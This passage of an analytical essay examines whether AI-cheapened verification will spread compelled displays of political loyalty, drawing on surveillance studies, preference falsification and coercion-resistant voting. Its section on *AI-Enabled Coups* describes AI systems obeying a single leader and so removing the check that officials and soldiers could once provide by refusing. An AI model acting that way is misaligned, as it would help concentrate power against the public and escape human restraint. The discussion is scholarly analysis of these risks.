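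Other cases provide more evidence of what officials wanted than of what they got. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. Another user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia and received only public information, without the organisers' names. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

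Not every office has cut staff. One report that the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to edit claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence campaigns, and that teams there had experimented with Chinese AI models. These operators mostly wrote posts and harassed critics, which may take more people than reading does. AI may also have let the same staff attempt more.

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was using digital tools to search visa and green card applicants' social media posts for signs of extremism or "antisemitic activity", according to Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025). In Turkey, The Insider reports, the security services compared street camera footage with social media profiles after protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists. In Belarus, the authorities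 reviewed video and photos of the 2020 protests and imprisoned people years after they had marched.

AI companies have better evidence than most outsiders because they can see what users typed. But they see only their own customers, so their reports miss any state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Some of the users were writing sales pitches or reports to their bosses, so they had reason to exaggerate. The claim about the Chinese religious affairs office is therefore good evidence that one office reorganised its work around AI, but little evidence of how many others have done so.

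All these governments were looking for critics, suspects or rule-breakers rather than people who had failed to show support. Klein said that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Checking loyalty would use the same abilities. An office that can rate thousands of posts for political sensitivity could rate them for enthusiasm by changing the instructions. The matching would often be easier because the patron starts with a list of names.

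## What a verified act tells a ruler: errors, faking and hidden opinion

An office that works from a list of names will sometimes accuse people who did what it asked. For example, a nurse goes to the rally, but the camera at the gate fails to recognise her under a scarf, and her name stays among the absentees. The false accusation rate, f, is the chance that the check marks a compliant person as absent.

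1. Going to the rally costs the nurse e, and she still loses F with probability f.
2. Staying at home costs her nothing unless the check catches her, in which case she loses F. This happens with probability p.
3. She is better off going if e + fF ≤ pF, which simplifies to (p − f)F ≥ e.

A check that accuses the obedient as often as the disobedient gives nobody a reason to comply, however harsh the penalty. Suppose people would pay $20 to avoid the rally, and the hospital catches half of those who skip it. A $40 penalty is enough to make them attend if the hospital never accuses anyone wrongly, but if it also accuses one in ten of those who attend, the penalty has to be $50.

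Small errors weaken the threat much less. If the check is right 99 percent of the time for both groups, the penalty has to be $20.41, compared with $20.20 if it made no false accusations. The same errors do more damage to the list of culprits. The table applies this check to a million people.

| Share who comply | Absentees caught | Obedient people accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
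| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |

As with the search for teachers' hidden accounts, a larger share of the results are wrong when there are few people to find. If a ruler has frightened nearly everybody into attending, most of the people listed as absent will actually have attended.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, apply this reasoning to security services that search a whole population for dissidents, and argue that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. Better accuracy would change it. If 99.9 percent of a million people complied, a check that was right 99.99 percent of the time would catch 1,000 absentees and wrongly accuse about 100 people, so only 9 percent of its accusations would be false. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for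 identifying known individuals in controlled settings, which is close to what a camera does at a rally gate but far from judging whether a teacher's praise is sincere.

A second check on everyone accused would achieve the same improvement if its errors were independent of the first check's, but often they will be related. For example, a nurse whose phone battery died will fail the location check and miss the follow-up call. Human reviewers could listen to her explanation, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that reviewing every alert creates a bottleneck and removes the speed that made automation attractive. A patron who only sends reminders has an easier time, because a clerk who has already voted can reply that she has, though a clerk who hasn't voted can give the same reply.

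Errors also accumulate. If people are checked weekly and errors occur at random, 41 percent of those who always comply will be falsely accused at least once within a year. If the errors instead affect the same few people every week because the software cannot read their faces, those people have almost no reason to keep coming.

Officials can also produce false accusations deliberately. China's pandemic health code gave each person a colour meant to reflect their risk of infection. During a run on rural banks in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Depositors could not protect themselves by following the health rules more carefully. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that false alarms teach people that compliance is "no guarantee of safety", and in the formula that belief has the same effect as a real rise in f.

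### Faked compliance

More accurate checking does not help if the evidence is false. An image model can make a picture of a teacher in front of a stage she never saw. A language model can write her praise of the mayor, and an agent can log in to her account every morning and post it. This kind of faking goes well beyond the scripts that Xuexi Qiangguo users ran to earn points.

Suppose attending the rally costs a teacher the equivalent of $20, a convincing fake photo costs $1, and she loses $40 if the school spots the fake. Faking is cheaper than going as long as she thinks the chance of exposure is below 47.5 percent. If the school instead fires people for faking, and dismissal would cost her $500, the chance has to be below 3.8 percent. The school can therefore deter most faking with a harsh penalty and a mediocre detector. But the detector will sometimes reject a real photo, and a teacher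 who attended the rally then faces a $500 penalty instead of $40.

How much a fake matters to the patron depends on what the display was for.

| What the patron wants | What faking does | What the patron can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A full square | Leaves it emptier than the photos suggest | Check people at the gate |
| A page full of praise | Fills the page just as well | Generate the praise without involving the teachers |
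| Evidence of effort | Removes it, since a model did the work | Ask for something in person, such as a speech at a staff meeting |
| A name attached to a public statement | Leaves the name in place | Make sure the account's owner approved the post |

If a display of loyalty is informative only because it takes effort, faking makes it uninformative. A weekly essay on the leader's thought used to show that an employee had given up an evening to write it, but a chatbot can now write it instead. A ruler who only wants a large number of displays no longer needs to coerce anyone, because software can fill a page with admirers more cheaply than a school can.

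When a patron needs people to attend in person, he and those who fake attendance compete over proof of identity. A mayor who receives 10,000 photos from a rally and sees a half-empty square knows that many of the photos are fake, but not which ones. He can send a code during the rally, demand live video or put a face-recognition camera at the entrance. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe detection and evasion as a continuing contest in which the authorities' models always lag behind people's behaviour. That seems right for dissidents, who choose how to hide, but a patron who compels an act is better placed because he decides what counts as evidence and can stop accepting photos at any time.

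Online, a ruler can require a verified identity. Chinese rules for AI-generated media and for generative AI services already include identity verification. A fingerprint taken at the moment of posting shows that a teacher pressed the button, but not who wrote the words. If fakes become common, displays that people must attend in person should become relatively more valuable to patrons, and these also demand the most of people.

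### Flattery in Chinese newspapers

To some patrons, it doesn't matter who wrote the words. *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008), by the political scientist Victor Shih, asks why Chinese officials praise their leaders in such embarrassing language. According to Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*, which tests Shih's method on later years, Shih analysed official newspapers in 22 provinces from 2000 to 2004 to measure how eagerly they echoed the "Three Represents", the doctrine of the party leader Jiang Zemin. Newspapers in provinces run by Jiang's protégés echoed it more.

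Shih's explanation is that such praise is risky. After Mao's death the party developed rules against personality cults, so an official who lavishly praised a living leader risked his colleagues' contempt. If the leader then fell from power, rival factions would be unlikely to take the official in. Only someone committed to Jiang would accept both risks, and Jiang could see from the newspapers who had. Szwarcberg makes a similar argument about Argentine rallies.

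A language model reduces neither of these harms to the speaker. An editorial drafted in ten seconds still appears in the province's official newspaper and still offends the leader's rivals. AI-written flattery can therefore remain a credible signal if the speaker loses alternatives by publishing it. Most teachers who praise a mayor have no rival faction to offend, so their praise carries much less information, whether or not AI wrote it.

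Zeng repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2012 with every province-level unit except Shandong and found the reverse. Protégés of Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, were less likely than officials with weaker ties to echo Hu's "Scientific Outlook on Development". Jiang's circle was also less likely to echo either leader's doctrine. Zeng suggests that known protégés had other ways to show loyalty, such as voting with their patron in the Central Committee or protecting his family's businesses, and could leave public praise to outsiders who hoped to be noticed. This is an inference from who did the praising, since the newspapers do not record motives. Whatever the motives, a ruler who ranked officials by how warmly their newspapers praised him would have identified his followers fairly well in 2002 and misjudged them in 2008, even with software that measured warmth perfectly.

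Praise also loses its meaning when it stops being risky. According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, the slogan "loyalty to the Party, loyalty to the General Secretary" does not appear in the People's Daily or in high-level speeches, but local officials know they can shout it with little or no risk and may please their superiors. *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost* (Azpúrua, 2025) summarises research by Jaya Wen of Harvard Business School, who found that corporate language also increasingly reflected party rhetoric from 2015, as firms tried to reduce the risk of expropriation. The results were mixed, possibly because a disloyal firm can write a paragraph of slogans as easily as a loyal one.

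### What full attendance hides

Even an honest and accurate record shows only what people did, not what they think. Preference falsification means expressing in public an opinion that one does not hold in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries.

In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so the choice depends on reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows with the number of people on that side. Integrity matters because people feel discomfort when they say what they don't believe. A person who privately dislikes the government keeps supporting it in public until the opposition looks large enough that the reward for joining it, plus the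 relief of being honest, outweighs the reward for staying. People who dislike the government most switch first. Each switch makes the opposition look larger, which may bring over the next person.

Kuran draws several imaginary societies. In three of them, nobody publicly opposes the government at the start:

- In the first, no rumour about the opposition's strength, however exaggerated, could start a revolution.
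- In the second, if people came to expect that more than half the population would side with the opposition, 80 percent would end up doing so.
- In the third, an expectation of just over 20 percent would be enough to bring everyone over.

The shares are weighted by influence, so an army officer in the capital counts for more than a villager. A government that took attendance in these three societies would find everyone present in all three, even though the third is close to collapse.

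Iran is Kuran's main example. Four years before the revolution, the Shah founded a party called Rastakhiz, or Resurgence, and most politically significant Iranians rushed to join. Many privately resented having to, according to accounts written after the Shah fell. Kuran notes that after a revolution people find it prudent to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government, so these accounts probably overstate the hidden opposition. The failure to predict the revolution is much better documented. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure, and even Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

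People can also hide part of what they think. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which people choose how much dissent to express based on how strongly they feel, how bold they are and how likely they think punishment is. A ruler who took their words at face value would notice some discontent but underestimate it.

Kuran's argument implies that stronger automated checks give a ruler more obedience but less information about what people think. Suppose 300,000 of a million state employees would attend a rally without pressure. If the check is weak, many stay away and the ruler learns roughly how unpopular the rally is. A check strong enough to bring everyone would produce the same crowd even if 900,000 had been willing, so he can't learn this from attendance. He could switch off the check in a few randomly chosen towns and count how many people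 still came, but this would work only if employees believed that nobody was counting. Those who believed it might also see, for the first time, how many of their colleagues stayed away.

The Russian authorities may have made a mistake of this kind in 2026, the year they expanded their checks on turnout. Russian Election Monitor argues that they misjudged the liberal party Yabloko. The party had last entered the Duma in 1999, with just under 6 percent of the vote, and had won 1.34 percent in 2021, so the election commission presumably expected it to stay marginal and let it register. Its 40-word programme called for a ceasefire and an end to fear, which made it the only party on the federal ballot that openly opposed the war. Visits to its website, internet searches for it and its poll figures rose sharply. On 10 August the Supreme Court struck its federal list off the ballot. A week later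 a court sentenced its deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, to 11 years in prison.

Russian Election Monitor interprets the episode as a sign that the authorities were losing the ability to gauge public feeling. That is plausible, but it infers what officials expected from what they did, and nobody knows how many votes Yabloko would have won nationally. In the Novgorod region, where its list stayed on the ballot, it passed the 5 percent threshold and took one seat. Wartime censorship could also have misled officials even without workplace checks. The episode does show the limits of a turnout database, which could record that a teacher had voted in every recent election but not that she had been waiting for somebody she wanted to vote for. The signs of Yabloko's popularity came from things people had done without being ordered to, such as searching for the party online.

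### Trying to see behind the display

Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes it harder for a ruler to use AI to work out people's real opinions from what they write, because frightened people leave less useful material to learn from. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. Yang found that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs it to work.

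More data did not easily solve the problem, although material from freer countries helped. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more sceptical about foreign data, because people inside China use coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms. Current models learn from text from all over the world and probably recognise veiled criticism much better than those in Yang's experiment, which dates from 2023 or earlier. But they still cannot read criticism that people don't write down, as in the protests of November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper.

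Some researchers have tried to measure loyalty without relying on what people say. At the end of June 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a state institute in eastern China, posted a video about a device for "party-building". Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* describes a researcher who sits at a screen, takes a test and receives a score. The device combined readings of facial expressions, brain waves and the skin's electrical conductivity. The institute said the device could measure how well party members concentrated on and absorbed political education, how grateful they felt to the party and how far they followed its lead. The institute had monitored 43 party members from its own research team, according to Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*. The post disappeared after a public outcry.

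The claim about attention is believable, since drowsiness and distraction have physical signs. The claim about loyalty is less believable, because a bored believer may stare out of the window while a critic may read every line closely to find the weak points. To train a machine to tell them apart, the institute would have needed people whose private loyalty it already knew. Its 43 volunteers were party members being observed by their own employer, so they all had a reason to look grateful. Kuran's problem of hidden opinion therefore affects the training data too, however good the sensors are.

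### Obedience without belief

A ruler may not need to know what people believe. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The enterprise headquarters delivers the slogan with his vegetables, and he has never thought about it. A woman who stops at the shop could say whether he had tomatoes but not what was on the poster, and she has hung a similar one in the corridor of her office.

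Havel's greengrocer has already voted as expected and signed what the authorities put in front of him. Havel argues that they still want a slogan in his window because thousands of unread slogans together form a "panorama" that shows people what everyone else is doing and what they must do as well. The greengrocer and the office worker ignore each other's posters, but by displaying them, each makes it harder for the other to refuse.

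Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, reaches a similar conclusion about Syria, where people praised President Hafiz al-Asad in terms that hardly anyone took literally. The government needed them only to act "as if" they revered him, and the more absurd the performance, the more clearly it showed that the government could make most people obey. In December 1995 the government released about 1,200 political prisoners on condition that they signed an oath of loyalty, which it can hardly have taken as proof that they had changed their minds. Wedeen's earlier article, *Acting “As If”* (1998), opens with a story she heard during fieldwork about an officer who ordered his soldiers to recount their dreams. One after another they described visions of the leader, including one of climbing ladders of fire to kiss his image. No instrument could have checked those dreams, but the officer only needed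 to hear each soldier say the words in front of the others.

On this view, faked sincerity doesn't threaten the patron, because nobody expected sincerity. The Hefei device might even have worked as a ritual, since a party member who lets someone measure her gratitude through electrodes on her head has obeyed, whatever score she gets.

It is hard to tell how much of Syria's obedience came from the displays. Wedeen notes that imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s as the cult partly replaced them, but Syrians had already seen the government crush the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982. People who remembered Hama might have stayed quiet even without the displays.

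Kuran's account is compatible with Havel's and Wedeen's, because his citizens also stay loyal in public when they expect others to. The same posters can therefore keep a population obedient and leave its ruler ignorant. Kuran's argument suggests that a patron who wants information should leave people some room to stay away. If he wants obedience, Havel's suggests making sure that people see one another comply, which many electronic checks fail to do. A Khabarovsk teacher who calls the "We Are Together" database from her kitchen shows the city's officials that she has obeyed, but her neighbours don't see it. Officials could make obedience visible again by publishing rankings, as some Chinese party apps do with their leaderboards. They could also fill social media with invented supporters, which would work as long as readers took them for real people.

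Private checks also hide refusals from the public. Havel imagines that the greengrocer stops putting up slogans, and that his superiors move him to the warehouse, cut his pay and threaten his children's education. Havel thinks they have to punish him because his refusal shows everyone that refusing is possible. If the greengrocer's duty had been to call a phone number, his superiors would have known about his refusal by evening, but people walking past his shop would not have noticed it.

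## Will cheaper checking bring more coercion? The forecast premise by premise

Once a phone call counts as proof of obedience, officials can demand one every week almost as easily as once an election. That possibility leads to a forecast that combines the models of Stokes, Becker, and Shapiro and Stiglitz, none of whom was writing about AI:

1. AI makes it cheaper to verify who complied.
2. The cost of verification was what kept patrons from demanding more.
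3. Patrons will use the saving to demand more acts from more people.
4. Those people cannot easily leave or fake compliance.
5. Compelled loyalty will therefore spread, and patronage will pay clients less.

### Whom a cheaper check would affect

AI makes checking cheaper, but ordinary software had already removed much of the cost. In the earlier example of 30 million posts a month, a simple program that counted plain shares saved about ten times as much as adding an AI model did. The case for an AI effect is therefore strongest where someone has to read, listen to or look at the evidence.

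It is less certain that cost was the obstacle, since a party that never checked its voters may have had no need to. But the condition pF ≥ e shows whose behaviour a cheaper check could change. Suppose an act costs people $20, and cheaper checks raise the chance of catching a refuser from 10 to 50 percent. People who stood to lose $200 or more were already obeying, because 10 percent of $200 is $20. People who stand to lose less than $40 will go on refusing. Only those in between will change what they do. In general, raising the chance of detection from p₀ to p₁ brings in the people for whom

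e/p₁ ≤ F < e/p₀

Checking software may therefore not increase obedience in a town with one big factory, where employers can already intimidate their staff without it, as *Hitting Them With Carrots* suggests. It may also change little in a city where anyone can find another job in a week. The formula implies that most of the change would come from people such as nurses and council clerks, who would mind losing a bonus but could manage without it. How many people are in this position is unknown.

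### What Chinese governments did with better surveillance

The closest evidence on how rulers use cheaper monitoring comes from China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts with a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people. Such a ruler relies on co-optation, which means winning support or quiet with benefits instead of punishment. He funds welfare and public services for everyone so that the mildly discontented will not join a protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper, and he can spend less on everyone else.

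Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts, using the uneven spread of a police surveillance system called the Golden Shield Project. Its first phase built population databases and put identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 did so later. Over the next two years, counties in the early prefectures increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than the others did. Their welfare spending still grew, but by about 31 million yuan less per county.

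The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners from lists that human rights organisations had compiled. The cameras were associated with about one extra political detention a year for every ten counties, nearly doubling the average of 1.3. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most dissidents by then, or that people may have learned to hide.

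The evidence on arrests and police spending is stronger than the evidence on benefits. The cameras had no measurable effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Hospital beds grew by 2.4 percent less in the pilot counties and grain output by about 5 percent less. Xu treats the grain result as a sign of lower spending on farming, but it could also reflect cities expanding over farmland, and expanding cities are likely places for a camera scheme.

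Xu's results are mixed evidence for the forecast. Better monitoring came with more coercion and slower growth in benefits, but the police targeted a small number of opponents, whereas the forecast is that patrons will make demands of many ordinary people. The benefits were also welfare for everyone, which is different from patronage. However, Xu could not rule out that local governments had moved some of the money into benefits for selected individuals, which would have been closer to a clientelist bargain.

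*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news sources reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchases of face recognition. When a prefecture had about 18 more of these events than usual in one quarter, its police signed about 0.7 more contracts for face recognition the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also looked only at differences in unrest that came from the weather, and again found that purchases followed unrest.

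The study used weather again to test whether the technology worked. In weather that favours protest, unrest rose less where the police already had more face recognition. In prefectures whose past purchases of it were one standard deviation above average, the increase was about a quarter smaller. Where prefectures had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the increase was less than half as large. Cameras without face recognition made no measurable difference.

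To test whether prefectures that bought AI were simply better governed, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by public bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. This supports their explanation but does not settle it, because the estimate for police AI is imprecise and differs from the estimate for other AI by only about one and a half standard errors, which could be due to chance.

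### From preventing protests to filling squares

Neither study counted rallies, loyal posts or signatures, so applying their findings to compelled loyalty takes several inferences. The technology is easy to adapt, since checking people by camera is simpler at the gate of a rally than in the street.

The way governments use surveillance to prevent protests may not carry over to compelled rallies. Police can prevent a protest by stopping a few organisers, without contacting most residents. A compelled rally needs thousands of people to act, so someone has to tell all of them what to do and threaten those who refuse. Xu argues that rulers have a reason to hide repression, because frightened people conceal their opinions and become harder to monitor. Rulers can't hide a compelled rally the way they can hide an arrest from most of the population, because everyone ordered to attend has to know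 about the order.

The police purchases also rose after unrest, which suggests that officials invest in control when they feel threatened, not just when the technology gets cheaper. Similarly, Russia's authorities assigned more people to check turnout in 2026 while the ruling party's approval was falling. The claim that patrons will use any saving to demand more is therefore too general. They probably will if they also want crowds or votes that they cannot get without coercion.

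### How many demands a job can bear

Employees who dislike new demands can leave, and each added duty gives them more reason to. It also weakens the threat of dismissal, because the job becomes less worth keeping. Suppose a clerk's job is worth $100 a month more to her than her next best option before any political duties. Each monthly duty is a $20 burden, and if her employer dismissed her, she would go eight months without a comparable job. With n duties a month, she obeys if

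p × 8 × (100 − 20n) ≥ 20n

The employer can demand two duties a month if it catches one refusal in ten, and four if it catches every refusal. A fifth duty would make the job no better than the alternative, so the employee would have no reason to stay.

In this example, perfect checking doubles the clerk's duties from two to four without changing her salary. Her $100 advantage now covers all four, so each duty costs the patron half as much. If patronage does become cheaper, clients may notice it as more work for the same pay.

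A patron could instead keep the duties the same and cut pay. In the earlier example, cheaper checks cut the monthly price of a client by a sixth, so the patron could buy a fifth more clients with the same budget. Whether his total spending falls depends on how much an extra client is worth to him.

People who fake compliance can keep their jobs without obeying, though a patron can prevent much of this faking by demanding acts in person. Collective refusal is harder for him to counter, but it is also harder to organise when checks are private and electronic, because nurses cannot see how many colleagues stayed away.

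### When pressure costs votes

Even a patron who can check everyone for free may lose support by doing so. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed managers and employees in eight countries for a book on employers who mobilise their workers at elections. George Washington University's *Workplace Politics* (2025) summarises their conclusion that the practice is common, often coercive and unpopular with many voters. Politicians use it less where voters are likely to find out.

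Publicity affects whether coercion gains a party votes. Suppose pressure on state employees brings the ruling party 20,000 extra votes and its rivals 10,000, since some employees vote as they please. The party's lead grows by 10,000. It also has 400,000 willing supporters. If all of them hear about the pressure, the party loses its gain once 2.5 percent stay home in disgust. If only one in ten hears about it, a quarter of those 40,000 would have to stay home.

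Cheaper checking does not reduce the risk that coercion will anger voters. It may increase that risk, because each additional employee who receives an order could send a screenshot of it to a journalist. A government that can falsify election results has less to fear from losing votes, so public anger should restrain coercion most where elections are fairly honest and the press is free.

One reply is that people resent software less than supervisors. Xu (2023) told college students in two regions of China about either digital surveillance or surveillance by people. Digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and to their view of the government's legitimacy, but both kinds discouraged them from taking part in politics. Xu attributes the difference to the fact that digital surveillance does not bring another person into someone's private life. If the same is true at work,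 a patron who replaced supervisors with a database could keep most of the fear and provoke less anger.

But the students were reacting to being watched. Someone who does nothing forbidden can ignore a camera, but a weekly demand takes up their time whoever checks it. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) proposes that people weigh the risks of surveillance against its benefits, and that their reaction depends on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether they know that the state intends to control them. An order to praise the mayor makes that intention obvious and offers no benefit such as less crime. People would therefore probably resent compelled displays more than cameras, although neither experiment tested this.

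China's pandemic controls show that anger can build up even when the checks are automatic. Local officials enforced lockdowns and health codes for nearly three years before protests broke out in November 2022. On 7 December the government announced its largest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a government tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may only have hastened the decision. Although the policy changed, the authorities later detained some of the protesters.

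### Rulers who would rather persuade

Some rulers avoid visible coercion because it spoils the image they want. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that many recent dictators have kept power by convincing the public that they govern well. They use propaganda, censor or buy off the well-informed, and conceal any violence they commit. If such a leader forced nurses to attend a rally, they would all see that he could not fill the square without threats. He might instead use AI mainly for better propaganda and quieter censorship.

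The argument is convincing for rulers whose popularity is partly real, but compelled displays can also help persuade people who do not know how the organisers got the crowd. Nurses ordered to attend a rally know why they came, but television viewers in another city see only a full square. *Spin Dictators* (Guriev and Treisman, 2022) includes Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Hugo Chávez's Venezuela among its examples, yet Singapore's ruling party tied housing services to ward results, and Venezuelan officials used petition signatures to dismiss opponents. Governments that invest heavily in persuasion may still punish disloyalty when they have the records to do it.

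Beraja and colleagues place these methods in a sequence. "Autocracy 1.0" rules by brute force and "Autocracy 2.0" by propaganda and censorship. In "Autocracy 3.0", the state uses AI to monitor and predict what people do, and shapes their behaviour with individually targeted incentives. Automatically checked loyalty acts would fit Autocracy 3.0. But the study's evidence concerns unrest, so it doesn't show whether rulers are giving up persuasion or adding new methods to it.

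### If machines replace soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raise a different possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. AI systems that did this work and obeyed only one leader would remove that restraint. The paper is about how a small group could seize power, but its argument also applies to patronage. A ruler who no longer needs a clerk's work has less reason to pay for her loyalty, even if he can check it cheaply.

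How much value a citizen's loyalty would lose depends on what the ruler wanted it for. AI could do her work as an administrator, and fake accounts could praise him online in her place. But AI could not replace her vote where officials count votes honestly. It also could not easily replace her in a public square, where other citizens would notice that nobody had come. Compelled voting and attendance should therefore outlast demands on people whose main value was their work.

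Demands on a few people could meanwhile grow. A ruler who depended on a hundred engineers and officers able to alter or switch off his AI systems would have strong reasons to watch each of them closely and pay them well. If the systems took over clerks' work, there would be fewer government jobs, and a dismissed clerk would take longer to find another. Employers could therefore pay the remaining clerks less for the same obedience. These are inferences from the rent formula, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not make them.

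So far there is only slight evidence of such a replacement. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Governments may still depend heavily on people, as Iran's did. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and help from foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A ruler who expects to need men to fire on a crowd still has good reason to care about their loyalty.

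### Four groups, four forecasts

Cheaper checking should affect groups differently, because patrons have different lists, penalties and reasons to ask. The forecasts for the four groups below are inferences from the models and cases, and no study has tested them.

State employees are the most likely to face more demands if the ruler wants turnout or crowds and the courts offer little protection. Their employer has a complete staff list, controls their pay and can contact them every day. In the Russian experiment by Frye and colleagues, employers' requests were the most effective. The new demands would probably be small and frequent, with quick reminders and mild penalties, since mass dismissals would leave schools and hospitals short of staff. If state jobs keep losing value, as they have in Russia, cheaper checks may only make up for the weaker threat of losing one.

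For people who live on benefits, the outcome depends on who can stop a payment. Where a local official can cut off a family without giving a reason, cheaper checks could bring the harshest coercion, because the official does not fund the benefit and software can suspend it. If the law fixes who is entitled and appeals work, little should change. Democratic government alone is not enough to prevent abuse. Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in the AI systems of both democracies and autocracies. Xu's results suggest that a government with better surveillance might also let welfare grow more slowly, without attaching political conditions to it.

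The change will probably be smaller and more uneven for private employees. *Workplace Politics* finds that politicians can get employers to mobilise their staff where firms depend on the state, cannot easily move their assets or can easily replace their workers. A mine that needs a government licence fits that description better than a software company with foreign clients.

Workers can still face political pressure in a democracy with a large private sector. In the United States, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez found that one in four employees had received a political message from a boss, and he lists new workplace technologies among the reasons such messages have become easier to send. Most of these messages are probably not orders, but his *Turning Americans into "Employee Voters"* describes an Ohio coal-mining firm whose managers told miners that they had to attend a rally for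 the presidential candidate Mitt Romney and would not be paid for it. Software that recorded who opened a message or came to an event would make it easier to turn a request into an order. Whether firms used it that way would depend on the law, the strength of unions and the risk of publicity.

The general public is the least likely to face individual demands. A self-employed plumber has no boss who can dock his pay, and checking the whole population would lead to many false accusations even if the error rate were low. Governments have more to gain from monitoring the public for dissent and showing it propaganda. This could change if a government tied something everyone needs, such as a travel permit or a bank account, to a political act.

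| Group | Signs that compelled loyalty is spreading | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| State employees | Demands continue between elections, and bonuses depend on records of attendance or posts | Managers have the records but do not use them, or refusals become too common to punish |
| Benefit recipients | Benefit databases include political acts, and payments stop after missed rallies | People who stay away keep their payments, and appeals restore payments that officials stop |
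| Private employees | Firms with state contracts start naming staff who ignored a political request | Messages remain optional, and firms drop them after publicity or lawsuits |
| General public | People need to sign or post something political to get an ordinary service | Monitoring grows, but people who stay silent keep their access to services |

The timing of new demands would help show their cause. If the cost of checking kept patrons from demanding more, demands should rise soon after a new checking system is introduced, even in years without elections. If demands rise only before difficult elections, and rise just as much in regions without the system, rulers are responding to political trouble and cheaper checking has made little difference.

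## Laws and voting systems that make compliance harder to prove

Easier verification does not help a patron whose clients have no evidence to show him. A secret ballot denies him that evidence only if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. If an employee could prove her vote, her employer could order her to do so and take a refusal as evidence that she voted against his wishes. Landlords in Chile lost control of farmhands' votes after the state made the ballot effectively secret in 1958.

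### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra applied this principle to electronic voting in 1994. *TRIP* (2022), a paper on registering online voters, credits them and two other researchers, who worked independently, with first presenting the problem of coercion in such systems. A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted. Electronic systems can easily fail this test, because a code that lets a voter confirm that the system counted her vote correctly may also let her employer check how she voted.

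An employer can coerce a voter without a receipt by standing behind her, taking her password or ordering her not to vote. To address such coercion, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a stricter standard in 2005, called coercion resistance. Under this standard, a coercer cannot tell whether a voter followed his orders, even if she is willing to follow them. He would then punish obedient and disobedient voters equally often (p = f), so no penalty would give her a reason to obey.

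Their method gives voters fake credentials. Suppose a school principal wants a teacher to vote online for the mayor:

1. The teacher registers in private. She receives a secret code, her real credential, and creates a fake one that looks the same.
2. The principal calls her to his office and watches her vote for the mayor. She uses the fake credential, and the system appears to accept the vote.
3. At home she votes for the candidate she prefers, using the real credential.
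4. During the count, the system removes the votes cast with fake credentials without revealing whose they were.

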